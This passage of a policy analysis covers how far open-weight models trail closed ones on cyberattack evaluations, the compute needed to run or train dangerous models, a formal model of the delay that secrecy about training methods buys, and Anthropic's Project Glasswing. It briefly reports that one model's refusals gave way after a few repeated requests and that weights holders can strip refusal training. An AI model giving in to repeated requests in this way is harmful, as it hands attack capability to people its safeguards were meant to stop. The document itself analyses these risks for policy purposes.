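| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI puts the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. That range fits GLM-5.2, the best open model AISI had tested, but understates how far V4-Pro trailed on the network attack.

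The open models were also cheaper to run. A 100-million-token attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model and $46 with GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28 on short tasks that both models solved every time. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

V4-Pro's safeguards barely hindered the tests, since it refused tasks only occasionally and complied after a few repeated requests. People who have a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse, and the developer cannot monitor or recall their copies. An open model can therefore be more useful to an attacker than an equally capable closed one.

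AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such simulations, and they lack active defenders. A model that stalls may lack hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI also did little to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suggests that the larger lag on long attacks reflects a general weakness of open models, which can look strong on tests but handle unfamiliar problems less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

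The July study did not establish whether open models would match the large jump in cyber ability that closed models had made in April, but by December one had. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's new model equaled Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and released its weights in November, about five months after Anthropic's model came out. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had already beaten the hardest network AISI had built by early December.

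All of these results concern cyberattacks, and AISI warns against applying them to other abilities. For general ability, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the lag at four to eight months.

### What it takes to run the largest open models

The best open models are too large for a home computer. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. The parameters alone would fill the memory of 18 H100s, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would fill ten. A group could keep some of the parameters in slower storage, but the model would then run far too slowly for a long attack.

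A group can solve this problem by renting three servers with eight H100s each, which would cost about $48 an hour at DeepSeek's assumed price. Those 24 H100s are far below the 760 or so at which the American remote-access rule applies. Adapting such a model takes more memory. Adjusting every parameter of V4-Pro in the usual way would require about 320 H100s, but a group can leave the original parameters fixed and train a small number of new ones.

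Smaller models are improving too. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a fixed average score on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to these benchmarks, which would exaggerate the trend.

### Training below any threshold that governments can monitor

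*The Closing Window*, which Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in August 2026, considers what would happen if governments decided to stop the training of more dangerous models. They would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute and move all large clusters into monitored data centers. This plan works only if training dangerous models requires large clusters and every model trained below the threshold is safe.

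Barnett argues that as training becomes more efficient, both conditions will eventually stop holding. Developers in monitored data centers could train a dangerous model without crossing the threshold, so governments would have to lower it. Later, clusters too small to monitor would be enough to train such a model. Distributed training, which links chips in different places, would speed this up by letting several small clusters work as one.

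Barnett focuses on training because dangerous models are much harder to control once they exist. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Its weights fit in about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

*How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At a realistic speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10^25 operations in a month and 10^26 in under ten months, which is enough to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. A cluster that satellites might miss could complete a comparable run within a year if its owner knew Anthropic's methods.

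Other evidence can reveal hidden chips. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located facilities holding only 15 percent of the total. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that governments could still track new chips and control known ones as compute thresholds fall, but that finding existing hidden chips would become infeasible. For now, hidden chips are mainly a problem with states, since a small group could not afford 10,000 H100s.

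Barnett's remedies go well beyond secrecy:

- Governments would track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and steer small buyers toward renting.
- They would keep chip production concentrated in a few places, where inspectors can count the output.
- They would develop ways to tell from a chip's activity whether it is training a model.
- If they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months, they would probably also have to restrict research into more capable AI and distributed training, and interview researchers to check compliance.

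Secrecy slows the spread of a method already discovered, whereas a research restriction tries to prevent the discovery. In his earlier study of 36 innovations, Barnett found that only very tight compute limits would slow such discoveries dramatically, and he suggested combining those limits with legal measures. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats secrecy as one of several ways to limit proliferation, along with securing model weights and restricting open releases.

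*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting the connections between groups of chips to restrict distributed training. For example, up to 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry a model's answers but not the much larger flow of data needed to train with other clusters. Scher and Thiergart expect the equipment to need only minor changes, though inspectors would have to visit the sites.

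Another proposal, Plan A, takes almost the opposite approach to secrecy. As backslashN describes it, developers would publish their advances, and this would be safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Anthropic's compute figures weaken that assumption. A commenter on backslashN's post concluded that covert projects would be easier than the plan's designers had thought, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

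Barnett makes a strong case for the direction of change but a weak one for its timing, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model will take or how many untracked chips would be too many. At the rates estimated earlier, a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP to train could be trained on 16 H100s roughly two to six years later. An open-weight model with the same capability would probably appear long before then.

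### Lower thresholds and capability tests

Defenders reply that thresholds were never meant to identify dangerous models by themselves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them as a first filter to pick out models for regulators to examine through tests and risk assessments. Regulators would update the threshold over time and add other measures.

Lowering the threshold means examining more models. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028 even if it stays at 10^25 FLOP. A threshold low enough to catch small groups would also affect much harmless work. Puri estimated that disinformation, voice-cloning fraud, fake images and similar campaigns need less computing power than ordinary jobs such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training recommendation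 systems.

Pretraining has also become a poorer guide to a model's total training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of the total when the European Union drafted the AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute to generate training data, distill models and teach them to reason, and the rules often don't count it. Counting the compute used to run models would not fix this for long, because *Beyond Training* predicts that efficiency gains will reduce that compute too.

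Capability tests measure danger more directly than compute thresholds do. They would identify a small but dangerous model that a threshold missed, and spare a large harmless one. But a regulator can test only the models it knows about, and a group training in secret will not submit one. Testing also happens after at least some of the training, when copies may already exist. An open-weight model can pass a test before release and become dangerous when someone adapts it. Barnett notes that even for known models, benchmarks often miss important abilities, and officials struggle to turn a score into a level of risk.

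Pretraining loss could give an earlier warning. Kaplan writes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on it. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect any gains from reinforcement learning.

Tests therefore work best on companies that cooperate with regulators. They can also slow small groups if they lead a developer to withhold a model's weights, because those groups then can't run or adapt the model themselves.

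### Narrow models

Some harmful models need so little compute that efficient training methods hardly matter. Puri cites experiments in which people could identify fake faces and voices only about 60 percent of the time. The face generator had under a billion parameters, and some of the voice generators had under 10 million. Ten V100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017, cost a few thousand dollars secondhand and could generate the material for any of the campaigns in Puri's study. The estimates assume models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which Puri acknowledges might not be good enough for every campaign.

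Biology is the more serious case. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Sixteen H100s could exceed it in about six months, and training AlphaFold took only a small fraction of that much compute. At this scale, a group is more likely to lack suitable data, biological expertise or a laboratory than compute, so restricting access to the most dangerous data would probably slow it more than hiding a better training method.

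A general model can supply some of the missing expertise. In a study by AISI, people without a scientific background who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing feasible instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with those who used only the internet. Writing feasible instructions is easier than carrying them out, and AISI tested only some of them in a laboratory. AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025. If open models trail by four to eight months in biology as well, they reached the same level by mid-2026.

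### Post-training methods

A better post-training method can help a small group immediately, because the group can apply it to a downloaded model that someone else has already pretrained. For example, DeepSeek's recipe for R1 made an existing model far better at math for about a twentieth of what that model had cost to train. Once DeepSeek published the recipe, anyone could try it on other open models.

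Some improvements, such as scaffolds, need no training. A scaffold is software that lets a model use tools, divide a job into steps and check its own work. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a set of software repairs by almost 40 percent over a basic setup. The advantage has since shrunk, perhaps because models have become better at organizing their own work or because the test has become too easy. A scaffold is ordinary code, so a group can copy it in minutes and use it with each new open model.

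Post-training at the frontier is much more expensive. According to Kimi, Moonshot's product site, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training compute, used for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Its score on the company's own test of long programming jobs rose from 55.95 to 61.2 percent without new pretraining. But Moonshot had to build and check a huge number of practice tasks, which a small group could not do.

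*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives one reason reinforcement learning is expensive. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score, so it can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less per hour of training. A group that knew Moonshot's method in full would still struggle to pay for the training.

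The methods most worth keeping from small groups are cheap ways to make an existing model more dangerous, such as a short fine-tuning recipe or a scaffold for cyberattacks. Publishing one could help such a group more than publishing a method that makes pretraining three times as efficient. The cheap methods are also among the hardest to keep secret, because many people can afford to test ideas on open-weight models and could discover them independently.

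## How much delay secrecy can buy

Secrecy about training methods is useful only if it delays a dangerous capability long enough for someone to prepare. A simple model can show roughly how long that delay might be and what it depends on. Several inputs are guesses, so the results are an illustration and not a forecast.

### A model of the delay

The model follows one actor that trains its own AI and cannot yet afford enough compute for a particular dangerous capability. It measures everything in powers of ten, so gains add instead of multiplying. For example, a yearly gain of 0.39 cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10^0.39, or about 2.5.

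- k is the gap between the compute the capability needs with today's public methods and the compute the actor can afford.
- s is the yearly efficiency gain from methods that developers share.
- p is the yearly gain from methods that they keep private.
- h is the yearly growth of the actor's own compute.
- L is the number of years before a private gain reaches the actor.

If developers shared everything, the gap would shrink by s + p + h each year. The actor would reach the capability after

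t = k / (s + p + h) years

With secrecy, the actor gets each private gain L years late. After t years it has only t − L years' worth of them, so it reaches the capability when

(s + h) × t + p × (t − L) = k

This gives t = (k + pL) / (s + p + h). Subtracting the time it would take without secrecy leaves

delay = pL / (s + p + h)

If the private gains never arrive, the gap shrinks by only s + h a year and the actor needs k / (s + h) years. The delay is then

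delay = kp / ((s + h)(s + p + h))

This is also the longest delay secrecy can cause, because once L exceeds k / (s + h), the actor reaches the capability with public methods before it learns any secret ones.

For example, suppose the capability takes 10^26 FLOP and the actor can afford 10^24, about a year's work for 80 H100s, so k is 2. Efficiency improves sixfold a year, split evenly between shared and private gains, which is roughly what the evidence on small models suggests, so s and p are 0.39 each. Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which gives an h of 0.15 for an actor with a constant budget. Raising h to 0.2 allows for a budget that grows about 12 percent a year. Private methods take one year to reach the actor.

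Without secrecy, the actor needs 2 / 0.98, or about 2.0 years. Secrecy adds 0.39 / 0.98 years, or 5 months. If nothing ever leaks, it adds 0.78 / (0.59 × 0.98) years, or 16 months.

The five-month figure also applies to secrets a company already has. If the company has a year's worth of unpublished methods and releases them all today, the actor gets the capability five months sooner than if the company keeps its one-year lag.

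### Which inputs matter most

The table shows the delay in months when one input is half or double its value in the example and the others stay the same.

| Input | Gains arrive after L years: halved | Gains arrive after L years: doubled | Gains never arrive: halved | Gains never arrive: doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gap, k | 5 | 5 | 8 | 32 |
| Shared gains, s | 6 | 3 | 30 | 7 |
| Private gains, p | 3 | 7 | 10 | 23 |
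| Growth in the actor's compute, h | 5 | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| Time before gains arrive, L | 2 | 10 | 16 | 16 |

When secrets eventually reach the actor, the delay depends mostly on L. It is always shorter than L, because the actor keeps advancing with public methods and new chips while it waits. In the example, each year of secrecy adds about five months of delay. The starting gap makes no difference, so a small group and a large state would face the same delay if everything else were equal.

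If nothing leaks, the length of the delay depends mostly on how fast public methods improve. An actor that can draw on fast public progress hardly needs the secrets, but it could wait years longer if there is little public progress.

The overall pace of progress, which researchers disagree about widely, changes the five-month figure little. With the same even split, the delay is 4 months for a threefold yearly gain and 5 months for a 16-fold gain. When progress is faster, each year of secrecy withholds more, but the actor also makes up the difference sooner.

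Secrecy and chip controls reinforce each other. If export controls stopped the actor's compute from growing, that alone would delay it by about 6 months. Adding a year of secrecy would bring the delay to 12 months, slightly more than the sum of the two separate delays.

### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that the actor has to train its own AI. If someone releases an open-weight model with the capability, the actor can download it instead. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyberattacks. When the actor can download a model, secrecy helps only by delaying the developer of that model. A developer with a third of the compute it needs (so k is about 0.5) would reach the capability in about 6 months if all methods were public and 10 if the leaders kept theirs secret for a year. Everyone waiting to download the model would also wait 4 months longer.

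Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, lets an actor skip part of the gap. If it cut the compute needed by a factor of ten, k would fall from 2 to 1 and the actor would reach the capability a year earlier, which is more than twice the delay a year of secrecy provides. Even perfect secrecy would then add only 8 months instead of 16.

The model also treats each efficiency gain as equally useful at every scale. If the leaders' private methods help the actor only half as much, measured in powers of ten (a 10-fold gain instead of a 100-fold one, for example), a year of secrecy delays the actor by 3 months.

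Finally, secrecy can slow the leaders. Aschenbrenner accepted that strict security might reduce research to 90 percent of its normal speed. Cutting both s and p by a tenth raises the actor's delay from 5 months to 7. But it also delays the leaders' next models, including any that defenders planned to use.

### What defenders could do with the time

The usual argument for delay is that it gives defenders a head start. A leading developer that discovers a dangerous capability can warn the government and use its own models to prepare, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The fixes remain in place after the delay ends, so even a temporary delay can have a lasting benefit. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader whose models are only slightly better can still run many more copies of them than its rivals can.

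Delay helps defenders only if the developer notices the dangerous capability, and some capabilities may become apparent only after many people have used the model. Someone also has to authorize and pay for the defensive work. Pilz and colleagues point out that companies may not build defenses unless governments hire them to, that automated defenses may need access to sensitive networks, and that protecting people from manipulation by AI could mean monitoring their private messages.

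Better models may not be enough for defense in biology, because a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. Governments could instead use the delay to control physical inputs by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting laboratory equipment. These measures take time to arrange. The duties in New York's RAISE Act start just over a year after its signing, so five extra months would mainly help a government that had already begun.

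A head start is also less useful if the danger is an AI that developers cannot control, because they could not safely use it for defense. Heim and Pilz argue that governments may then need ways to delay the capability's spread substantially, including tighter control over access to compute.

### Project Glasswing

The best-documented attempt to use a head start began on April 7, 2026. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. It withheld the model from the public because the safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. In June it extended the program to about 150 more organizations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

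Finding flaws turned out to be easier than the rest of the work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. A public dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) gives the totals for all its Claude models as of November 2:

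| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to the maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Glasswing had then been running for almost seven months, somewhat longer than the five-month delay in the worked example. Maintainers had patched 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, or about 90 a month. At that rate, five more months would produce about 450 patches, enough to clear a tenth of the remaining reports, and sixteen more months would clear about a third. A patch also protects only the users who install it.

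VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, counting only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Neither figure covers flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, so the program's total benefit is probably much larger than the dashboard suggests.

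Some of the unpatched reports may not need a patch. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, although a change in record-keeping might explain part of such a sudden rise. Attackers could also find the flaws during that wait.

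The main constraint was a shortage of people. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that it still lacked enough people to check the flaws its models had found. Some maintainers had already asked it to report flaws more slowly. The team that handles vulnerability reports for the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped all security work for almost three weeks in September and October (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). Unpaid volunteers do most of this work for JavaScript projects, and the team wanted to show that volunteers could take a break. Despite the break, September was the team's busiest month on record.

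Companies that repair their own code can move much faster because they do not have to wait for an outside volunteer to read a report and agree to a fix. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made one of the largest jumps AISI had seen in the ability to carry out long cyberattacks. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a newer Anthropic model from June. For attackers who relied on open models, the delay was therefore only about seven months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry separately estimates a similar lag for another Chinese model, GLM-5.3.

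In October the industry faced a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize, but thought the heavy workload for security teams looked like "the system working". These events do not show how much harm the head start prevented, because nobody can observe how October would have gone without Glasswing.

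The case is also an imperfect test of secrecy about training methods. Defenders gained time because Anthropic withheld a finished model, and keeping its methods secret helped only insofar as it slowed other developers. But the same shortage of people to make repairs would limit the benefit of any delay. Doubling the rate of open-source patching would have produced as many extra patches in those seven months as another seven months of delay. Paying maintainers, or having developers send a tested fix with each report, might therefore do more for this software than keeping a training method secret for another year.
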